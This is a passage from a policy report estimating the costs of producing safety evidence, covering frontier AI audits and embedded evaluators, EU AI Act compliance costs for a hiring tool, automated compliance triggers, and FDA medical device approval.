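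IFP's staff cost of $350,000 per person a year gives a rough check on these prices. At that rate, the AAL-1 estimate pays for a team of five for two to four months, which fits the expected length. For AAL-2, $1 million pays for six people for nearly six months. The estimates for the higher levels look low. Even $5 million a year would employ only about 14 people, with nothing left for computing. At AAL-3, they would have to monitor every model and major decision at a company with thousands of staff. AAL-4 would also need several independent teams and hardware specialists.

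### Embedded evaluators and the $1 billion commitments

Anthropic has started paying for more permanent oversight. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over the next five years.

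That is an average of $200 million a year from each company, which would buy 200 AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, although only a handful of companies train frontier models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the price of an audit covers one engagement with a set scope, while spending on capacity can include recruiting and training staff, writing tests and building secure facilities. These may all serve many evaluations over many years, possibly at other developers too.

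Not all of the $1 billion is a cost of producing safety evidence. Accenture's work will include attacking models and testing safeguards, and Anthropic would need some of that work anyway. Neither company has published a breakdown, and the sums are expected future investment, so we can't calculate a price per audit from them.

Frontier AI auditing needs more capacity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees at the end of 2025. METR, one of these non-profits, had between 21 and 50. If new laws and voluntary commitments raise demand faster than evaluators can hire, fees will probably rise or audits will become shallower.

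The cost of METR's arrangement with Anthropic is easier to estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If each employee cost $350,000 a year, the six would cost $2.1 million a year, excluding computing costs. Similar teams at all six companies in the White House accord would need 36 people, about as many as METR employed at the end of 2025.

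The annual cost is close to the estimate for AAL-3, but the auditors' powers are weaker. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR still has better terms than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review.

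A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to AI companies' staff to act as a check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority still holds, because no law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators. But there is some evidence of METR's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator that published only welcome findings would have left out.

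### Safety documents and internal audit

Auditors work largely from documents the developer has already written. The most important are the safety framework, the reports released with new models (system cards), and risk reports, which assess the dangers of a company's models more broadly. Some documents need two versions. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and published a redacted one, so Anthropic's staff had to decide line by line what the public could see.

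The next table estimates what a large frontier developer spends on this work in a year. As before, the lower figures use $350,000 per employee and the upper ones $1 million. The staff numbers are again assumptions, because developers do not publish them. The estimates exclude the cost of running the tests.

| Document or function | Assumed staff | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | 3 a year, 0.5 to 2 person-years each | $0.5 million to $6 million |
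| Risk reports | 2 a year, 1 to 3 person-years each | $0.7 million to $6 million |
| Safety framework | 1 to 3 people to revise it and keep records | $0.35 million to $3 million |
| Internal audit | 5 to 15 people | $1.75 million to $15 million |
| **Total** | **9.5 to 30 person-years** | **about $3.3 million to $30 million** |

The upper total is nine times the lower one, and uncertainty about staff numbers accounts for about as much of that gap as uncertainty about pay. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even $30 million is 0.06 per cent of revenue.

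Internal audit makes up about half of the estimate. An internal audit team checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board, so that the managers who run the controls do not also judge them. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them decide who does the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options but does not estimate their costs.

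Their ratings show that the cheapest audits reveal the least about technical safety. Governance audits, which check matters such as whether the right people approved a release, cost little, hardly disturb development and stay current longest, but they cannot show that a filter works. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Audits of the models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, fall in between.

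A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Its own auditors can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and seems more independent, though it knows the technology less well and needs access to more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists. Companies can also change their arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British digital bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

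High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, which is slow for a company that releases several major models in that time. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they would add to spending on auditors' salaries, and each would bring another round of interviews and document requests that leaves safety staff less time for safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for urgent problems, which give more limited assurance.

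### What delay costs

An audit that runs alongside other work may cause no delay, but it becomes expensive when a developer has to hold back a model until the auditors finish.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. Because the wait is itself a safety practice, it is mainly an implementation cost. It would be an evidence cost if a developer spent the 14 days waiting for outsiders to complete their tests.

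The cost of a 14-day delay depends on what the developer gives up. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and a new model would make that research 5 per cent more productive, going without the model for 14 days would cost about $19 million. Delaying public release could cost far more. If the model would add 10 per cent to annual revenue of $50 billion, each day of delay would postpone about $14 million in sales, and 14 days about $190 million. These figures are illustrative, and some of the sales would be postponed rather than lost. Even so, delaying release by one day could cost more than a year of auditing at any level in Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

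Developers therefore have a strong reason to prefer audits that do not delay releases, even if the auditors charge more. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a six-month audit of one model might end after its successor had appeared. Auditing the whole company on a regular schedule avoids this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes such an assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising than reviews at each release for judging whether models might act against their developers' intentions. However, a new model may be in use for months before the next assessment.

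### Who pays the auditor

Evaluators of frontier AI currently get their money from donations and from the companies they assess. When the company pays, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favorable result in the current audit, but the auditor may still want another contract or fear losing access to future models. According to Brundage and colleagues, similar arrangements in finance led to rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis.

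Financial auditors limit this pressure by avoiding too much dependence on one client, often with a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Such a rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten equally large clients to keep each at 10 per cent, and there may not be that many. The auditor could take on other customers, but selling them consulting or software creates new conflicts.

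Business ties can complicate the relationship further. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic, is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore depends on Anthropic's product and is also an important customer. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, but says pooled or government money would be better and that neither yet exists.

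A pooled fund would collect money from all developers and let an independent body choose and pay the auditors. A levy of 0.01 per cent on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but some refuse to cover any harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence about which works best beyond a few studies, such as a field experiment on who pays auditors.

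Donors already cover part of the cost, and METR credits them with helping it hire researchers and operations staff. METR still needs the developers' permission to see their models. Donors can also change their priorities, so they are an uncertain source of money for audits the law requires every year.

Government testing would spread the cost across taxpayers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP estimates CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations, before support staff and other overheads. Computing would account for about $6 million, so most of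 the money would pay for people.

Even with $84 million, CAISI would not replace private auditors, because its planned work focuses on what models can do and barely covers how companies make decisions. Governments also struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that private organisations do the audits while public bodies set the standards and supervise them. Developers would still pay for their own staff time and any delay, whoever paid the auditors. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

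## What companies that build on AI models pay for compliance

Downstream developers pay far less for assurance evidence than frontier developers do, but most of them are far smaller. A company with 50 employees and one high-risk product might pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the EU's AI Act. That estimate comes from a 2021 study that predates the final law and relies heavily on interviews with one expert.

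### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets into a university. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that needs outside assessment under the laws in Annex I.

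Take a company that uses a frontier developer's language model to build a tool for ranking job applicants. It has to provide:

- **Risk management:** a continuing process for finding ways the tool could harm people, such as marking down applicants with career breaks, and for reducing those risks.
- **Technical documentation:** a file that describes the tool, its data and its test results in enough detail for an authority to check that it meets the Act's requirements.
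- **A quality management system:** one that also covers complaints and names the people responsible for each procedure.
- **Conformity assessment:** one that covers the quality system as well as the tool.
- **Monitoring after sale:** a plan for collecting data on how the tool performs in use, and reports to the authorities on serious incidents.

Most of these duties involve both implementation costs, such as correcting bias in the tool, and evidence costs, such as writing up the tests for an authority.

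The maker of the hiring tool can do the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Makers of Annex I products follow the procedure that already applies to the product, which often involves a notified body.

Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company and its language model supplier must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. When a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help it with documents and access for testing, unless the provider has clearly stated that the system may not be put to high-risk use.

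### The deadlines as of December 2026

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the hiring tool;
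- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Without a standard, it must work out for itself, often with lawyers, how much testing is enough. Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others are still in development.

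Products already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same product model. Companies therefore have a reason to release early and avoid major changes, including some that would make a product safer. The exemption may not last long for software whose maker regularly moves it to a newer AI model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

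The amendments also let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and meet parts of the quality system requirement in a simpler way. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That is a fair criticism of the delay, since postponing a cost does not reduce it. The simplified form could reduce costs, but the European Commission still has to write it.

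### Where the figures come from

The main cost study is the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission paid for while drafting the Act. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led the work with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study contains two estimates that people often confuse.

The smaller figure is €29,277 a year for a single AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. It covers five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The last two make up 63 per cent of the total, so most of the spending goes towards making the system safer rather than proving that it is safe. Renda and colleagues expected the cost to be about 36 per cent lower by 2025, because companies already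 do some of this work and would get better at the rest.

The larger estimate concerns certification. It is usually quoted as €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The table shows what the estimate contains for a company with 100 employees. (The study prints the two column headings the wrong way round, but its text makes clear which is which.)

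| Cost | No existing quality system | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100 to €160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100 to €97,650 | €65,100 to €97,650 |
| Document the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Document one product | €10,000 to €30,000 | €10,000 to €30,000 |
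| Outside review of the product file | €3,000 to €7,500 | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| **Total, once** | **€193,000 to €330,050** | **€117,750 to €174,800** |
| Annual audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| Compliance manager | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| **Total, each year** | **€71,400** | **€71,400** |

The quality system accounts for less than half of the headline figure. Audits, documentation and outside review are the costs most clearly tied to producing evidence, and they make up about 42 per cent of the total one-off cost for a company that starts without a quality system.

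These figures come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Renda and colleagues showed his estimates to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded considered them the most realistic. Nobody measured what companies had spent. Medical devices are also an imperfect model for hiring tools, because device makers usually face outside audits that makers of hiring tools can avoid.

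Some of the study's cost assumptions are probably too low. It prices staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at the workshop considered unrealistic for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the annual cost from €71,400 to €133,800. The study also leaves out the cost of delayed sales and outside legal advice. It found that advisers charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, so 100 hours would add €25,000 to €160,000.

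Renda and colleagues also considered a cheaper route, in which a notified body examines one AI system instead of the company's whole quality system. They put its cost at €16,800 to €23,000. But the experts they consulted said that notified bodies rarely if ever examine software this way, because nobody can test software exhaustively and the assessor could be liable for a defect it missed.

### The dispute over €400,000

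In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wrote that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that required a quality management system. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that its own study contained different numbers, and suggested that the Center had simply added €330,000 to €71,400. CEPS also said that only a company without a quality system would pay the full amount, and that costs fall for later products once the system exists.

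The Center's figure of €400,000 is easier to defend than this reply suggests, because it is near the top of the study's range. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company with 100 employees and no quality system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year to set up and maintain a system and assess one product. The Center's mistake was to apply the figure to small businesses in general, since the study's upper estimate for a company with 50 employees is €319,000.

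CEPS is right that a company doesn't pay to set up a quality system twice, but its study estimates that a company that already has one would still pay €117,750 to €174,800, mostly for audits and information security. An existing system therefore saves roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the one-off cost.

CEPS had a stronger case against the Center's other headline claim, that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, but the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 per cent of the total. The study's projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion for the five requirements, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment.

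### Later estimates

The 2021 figures still circulate. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), an October 2026 article on a South Korean news site, put the cost at about €29,300 per system a year, which matches the study's figure after rounding. A recent estimate may therefore not be based on new data.

The high-risk duties have not started, so no estimate can yet be based on the full cost of complying. This also applies to industry studies, such as the German AI Association's 2025 study. Companies can report what they have spent on preparation, but to estimate the rest they have to guess what standards and authorities will require.

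California's official estimates are also forecasts. The state put the initial cost of its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency later wrote rules under that law on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. It first estimated that they would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. This drop of about two thirds shows how much such forecasts depend on which companies and uses a rule covers. The totals include both the cost of protecting people and the cost of proving it, so they can't be compared directly with the EU figures for one product.

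Even past spending on compliance is hard to measure. Renda and colleagues collected surveys on the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one, 51 per cent of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000. In another, by DataGrail, which sells privacy compliance software, 74 per cent of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than $100,000. The surveys covered different companies and may have counted different things, and DataGrail benefits if compliance looks expensive.

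### A company with 50 employees and one product

Renda and colleagues adapted Cobbaert's figures to smaller companies by treating half of most one-off costs as fixed and letting the other half grow with the number of staff. They treated the annual costs as entirely fixed. For a company with *n* employees, up to 100, the first-year cost is

cost = *F* + *V* × *n*/100

where *F* is the fixed part and *V* the part that depends on size. In the low estimate for a company without a quality system, *F* is €167,100 and *V* is €97,300. With 50 employees, the cost is €167,100 + €48,650, or about €216,000.

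The next table applies this method to three companies with 50 employees each. One has no quality system. The other two have one, but only the last already employs someone who maintains it and can take on the AI work. The self-assessment rows exclude payments to outside assessors.

| | No quality system | Existing system, new compliance manager | Existing system and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment, first year | €216,000 to €319,000 | €159,000 to €202,000 | €97,000 to €140,000 |
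| Outside assessment, each later year | €71,400 | €71,400 | €9,000 |
| Self-assessment, first year | €156,000 to €231,000 | €99,000 to €114,000 | €37,000 to €52,000 |
| Self-assessment, each later year | €62,400 | €62,400 | no extra cost |

The last column matters because the study is inconsistent about the compliance manager. Its tables include €62,400 a year for one at every company, but its text describes this work as normal practice for a company that already has a quality system. If the text is right, a company with a system and a manager would pay about €133,000 to €176,000 over five years with outside assessment, while a company starting from nothing would pay about €500,000 to €600,000.

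The maker of the hiring tool can assess itself, so if it has no quality system, a realistic first-year cost on the study's assumptions is €156,000 to €231,000. By the same method, a second product would add only €7,500 to €22,500 for documentation, plus €2,250 to €5,600 if an outside body had to review the file.

The method is least convincing for very small companies. Its first-year estimate for a company with ten employees is at least €177,000 with outside assessment, partly because it includes one employee working full-time on compliance. Such a company would more likely give the job to someone part-time, and under the amended Act a quality system should be proportionate to the organisation's size. Even so, much of the cost is fixed, which affects competition between large and small companies.

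### Automating compliance

AI could reduce these costs because much of the work is reading, writing and testing on a computer. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks that AI agents could take over, such as running safety tests, attacking a model to find weaknesses, watching for incidents, following changes in the law, turning legal requirements into company procedures and filing reports. Companies already use AI for some of these tasks.

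Other costs would remain because AI agents cannot guard a building, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. They would reduce a notified body's fees only if the notified body also automated its work and passed on the savings. For the company with 50 employees and no quality system, payments to outside assessors make up €60,000 to €88,000 of the first-year cost. If AI halved the compliance manager's work, the annual cost would fall from €71,400 to €40,200.

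The paper proposes using this trend to decide when rules should start. A law could include an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps the rules from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The example in the paper is a law against exporting the weights of AI models that would help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to:

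- wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model;
- be available to all affected companies on fair terms;
- produce a summary that a person can easily check.

A trigger of this kind would limit costs for every company, whereas most current AI laws protect small companies by exempting them. It would also give developers a reason to build compliance tools, because a market would open once the tools were good enough. The paper acknowledges that AI models might gain dangerous abilities before the tools are ready, leaving the public unprotected.

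Proving that a tool meets the trigger could be difficult. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models would require testing it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. That many may not exist. False alarms are a problem too, because if 1 per cent of models are dangerous, a tool that just meets both error limits would flag as many harmless models as dangerous ones.

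The main objection to automated compliance is that the authority may learn less from paperwork that is cheaper to produce. A detailed technical file is useful partly because it is hard to write without having done the work it describes. Suppose that 80 per cent of companies are careful and all of them can produce a convincing file, but only a fifth of careless companies can. After reading a convincing file, the authority can raise its estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 80 to 95 per cent. If AI lets every careless company produce an equally convincing file, that estimate stays at 80 per cent.

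*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that companies using approved tools properly could face fewer inspections or be presumed to comply, and would lose this protection if they gave a tool false or incomplete information. But an authority that inspects these companies less often is less likely to find out.

The objection is much weaker for tests that an authority can repeat. If rerunning a bias test on the hiring tool costs €100 instead of €10,000, the authority can test 100 products for the price of one and choose the test data itself. A careless company cannot pass such a test just by writing a better report.

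## What medical device approval shows about the cost of evidence

The cost estimates for AI regulation are forecasts, but medical device makers have had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1976, so researchers can study what companies spent and what happened to their devices. A high-risk device costs tens of millions of dollars to bring to market. The FDA's fee is about 1 per cent of that, and clinical trials cost far more than the fee.

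### The two main routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually only have to register their facilities. Most Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The maker can often show this with laboratory tests and a description of the device.

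Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA). The maker has to use clinical evidence to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Companies usually start with a feasibility study on a few dozen patients and then run a larger pivotal study to find out how well the device works. Before starting a US study that puts patients at significant risk, a company needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption.

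Nearly all devices that need FDA review take the cheaper route, 510(k) clearance, rather than premarket approval. Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA granted an average of 2,825 clearances through 510(k) and 31 original premarket approvals a year (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*).

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees for October 2026 to September 2027. A 510(k) application costs $28,653 and a PMA application $636,732. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. Most makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each facility.

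### What companies spend

The best-known figures on total cost come from a survey by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. They asked executives how many months each stage of development took and how much their company spent per month, then multiplied the two. On average, a 510(k) device cost about $31 million, including $24 million on stages linked to the FDA, and a PMA device cost about $94 million, including $75 million on those stages. Today's fees equal about 0.1 per cent of the first total and 0.7 per cent of the second, and these shares would be smaller if the 2010 costs were adjusted for inflation.

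The response rate was low. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, sent the survey to its 260 members, and 80 gave interviews. Venture capital firms could have forwarded it to about 750 companies, of which 131 gave usable answers. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, said that a good study needed a response rate of 35 to 40 per cent, according to MedCity News' *Stanford report on medical device regulatory costs ‘highly flawed’*. Companies with complaints had more reason to respond, although some told the researchers that they stayed silent for fear of retribution from the FDA.

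The people behind the survey also had an interest in the result. Trade and venture capital associations supported the survey, and Makower was a partner at a venture capital firm and ran a device company. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations but did not assess the method.

The survey's definition of FDA-linked spending is the largest problem for estimating the cost of evidence. It included everything a company spent during the relevant months, even rent and the salaries of engineers who may have been improving the device. It also included the full cost of clinical trials, which companies run both to learn whether a device works and to persuade the FDA. Makower and colleagues acknowledged that most respondents were probably developing new technologies that needed clinical data. Their $31 million figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary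 510(k) device that relies on laboratory tests.

*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) gives a later estimate that separates the stages more clearly. It combines trial records, FDA data, commercial figures on cost per patient and interviews with nine experts, and covers only Class III devices that treat patients. The table gives its averages in 2018 dollars. The right-hand column adds the cost of failed projects and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

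| Stage | One device | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Development before trials in patients | $20.0 million | $442.8 million |
| Feasibility study, 42 patients | $1.4 million | $10.0 million |
| Pivotal study, 565 patients | $30.7 million | $66.7 million |
| FDA review | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| **Total** | **$54.0 million** | **$522.1 million** |

The right-hand total is so large because only about 14 per cent of projects reach the market, so the total for each success includes the earliest-stage costs of roughly six failures. The data are also weakest for that stage, since its cost and success rate come from the nine experts.

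On these figures, producing evidence for one device could cost between $1.9 million and $34 million. The lower figure counts only the FDA review and is 3 per cent of the total. The higher figure adds both trials and is 63 per cent. The true figure depends on how much of the trials a careful company would have run for its own purposes. AI developers face the same difficulty in separating these costs when they attack their own filters and later send the results to a regulator.

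The two studies differ most on the cost of the review itself. Obtaining approval accounted for about 20 per cent of the survey's PMA total, or roughly $24 million in 2018 dollars, about 12 times the later estimate. Sertkaya and colleagues explain that the survey included a company's running costs during the review, which their own estimate excludes. A small company with a single product has to pay its staff while it waits, without the income that a large company can earn from other products.

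### What waiting costs

For companies in the survey, each extra month of a 510(k) review cost more than $520,000, or about 18 times the current application fee. Each month of waiting for permission to start a PMA device's trial cost more than $750,000. Respondents waited an average of nearly 14 months for it, which would cost about $10.5 million at that rate.

The survey's comparison with Europe is less reliable. PMA devices took an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months for European certification. Shuren objected that US companies talk to the FDA while a product is still in development, so the US count starts earlier. An FDA spokesman said the study "compared apples to oranges", according to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010). Makower replied that the real problem was how hard it had become to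 get permission for a trial. Both points could be true, so the 43-month gap is a poor measure of the delay the FDA causes.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) makes a cleaner comparison within the United States, between the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk cardiovascular device and the companies that followed. The first entrants spent about 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market.

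Technological novelty explained little of the difference, but approval was faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that type of device. This suggests that pioneers pay to work out what evidence the regulator will accept, and their competitors then benefit. A regulator can reduce this part of the cost, without accepting weaker evidence, by stating its requirements early.

### Whether the cheaper route is less safe

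Recall counts alone don't show how dangerous 510(k) clearance is. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of the 113 recalls in the most serious category between 2005 and 2009 involved 510(k) devices. These devices make up about 99 per cent of those that the FDA clears or approves, so they would account for most recalls even if each one were fairly safe.

Dubin and colleagues allowed for this by following 28,556 devices and measuring the time until each one's first recall. The chance of a recall within nine years was 32 per cent for PMA devices and 13 per cent for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls, the most serious kind (Class I devices are the lowest-risk kind), the chance was about 6 per cent for PMA devices and 1 per cent for 510(k) devices. Some earlier studies had found the opposite, probably in part because they counted approved modifications to PMA devices as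 separate devices, which made recalls look rarer.

PMA devices are riskier to begin with, since a faulty pacemaker can kill someone more easily than a faulty wheelchair. These results therefore do not show that clinical trials make devices less safe. To isolate the effect of the regulatory route, researchers would need to compare similar devices that faced different requirements.

Comparisons among 510(k) devices give better evidence of a weakness in the route itself. A company may use a recalled device as the predicate for a new one. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, found that devices whose predicates had undergone a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves.

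*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 cleared devices, of which 11.4 per cent were later recalled. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of recall. Only 0.8 per cent of devices cited such predicates, and some types of device may be harder to make safe. But a predicate's recall history takes little work to check, and the studies suggest that it contains useful information about the new device.

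Equivalence can also weaken over many generations of devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a series of small changes in materials, power sources or the part of the body treated can produce a very different device. Each maker shows that its device resembles the previous one, but nobody has to test the latest device against the original. The paper links this process to failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

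Surgical meshes show how little clinical evidence such a chain may contain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before the 1976 law, including Mersilene Mesh, which had 183 descendants. Six had no public summary in the FDA's database. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and presented no clinical data. The companies may have had more evidence than they published, but surgeons and patients could not see it.

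Many recalled medical devices that use AI also lacked clinical validation, according to a study reported by MedTech Dive. The share without it was about 40 per cent for devices from private companies, 78 per cent for those from larger public companies and 97 per cent for those from smaller public companies. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, linked this to the 510(k) route and suggested that clearance could expire after five years if the maker still had no clinical or real-world data.

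More expensive evidence also has limits. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of them had undergone a serious recall by July 2025. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but pivotal studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

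Using a control group predicted fewer of the most serious recalls, known as Class I, but most other features of the trials did not predict recalls. Class I recalls affected 33 per cent of devices whose trial had no controls, 12 per cent of those whose trial used controls from another time and 6 per cent of those with a control group in the same trial. Companies may run weaker trials when a device or disease is hard to study, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern suggests that a regulator should care more about whether a trial has a proper comparison than about how much it cost.

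### What happened when the FDA asked for less

An ideal study of evidence costs would change what companies have to prove without changing the devices. The FDA comes close to this when it moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which requires less evidence. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared how outcomes changed after such moves with how they changed for similar devices that stayed in their class. Subtracting one change from the other removes trends that affected both groups.

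| Outcome | Class III to II: PMA to 510(k) | Class II to I: 510(k) to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | at least 140 per cent more | 62 per cent more, but not significant in his preferred comparison |
| New companies | 600 per cent more, from 0.1 a year | 72 per cent more in patent data |
| Price of procedures | no clear change | 32 per cent lower |
| Serious harm | no consistent change, possibly more hospitalisations | 61 to 71 per cent fewer hospitalisations |

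The left-hand column is strong evidence that the cost of producing evidence influences what companies build. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from Class III to Class II in 1994, and a patent later worth $930 million followed. After such moves, the least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50 per cent. However, the FDA made only 12 of the moves in the study on its own initiative, and it chose device types whose risks it thought lighter rules could control.

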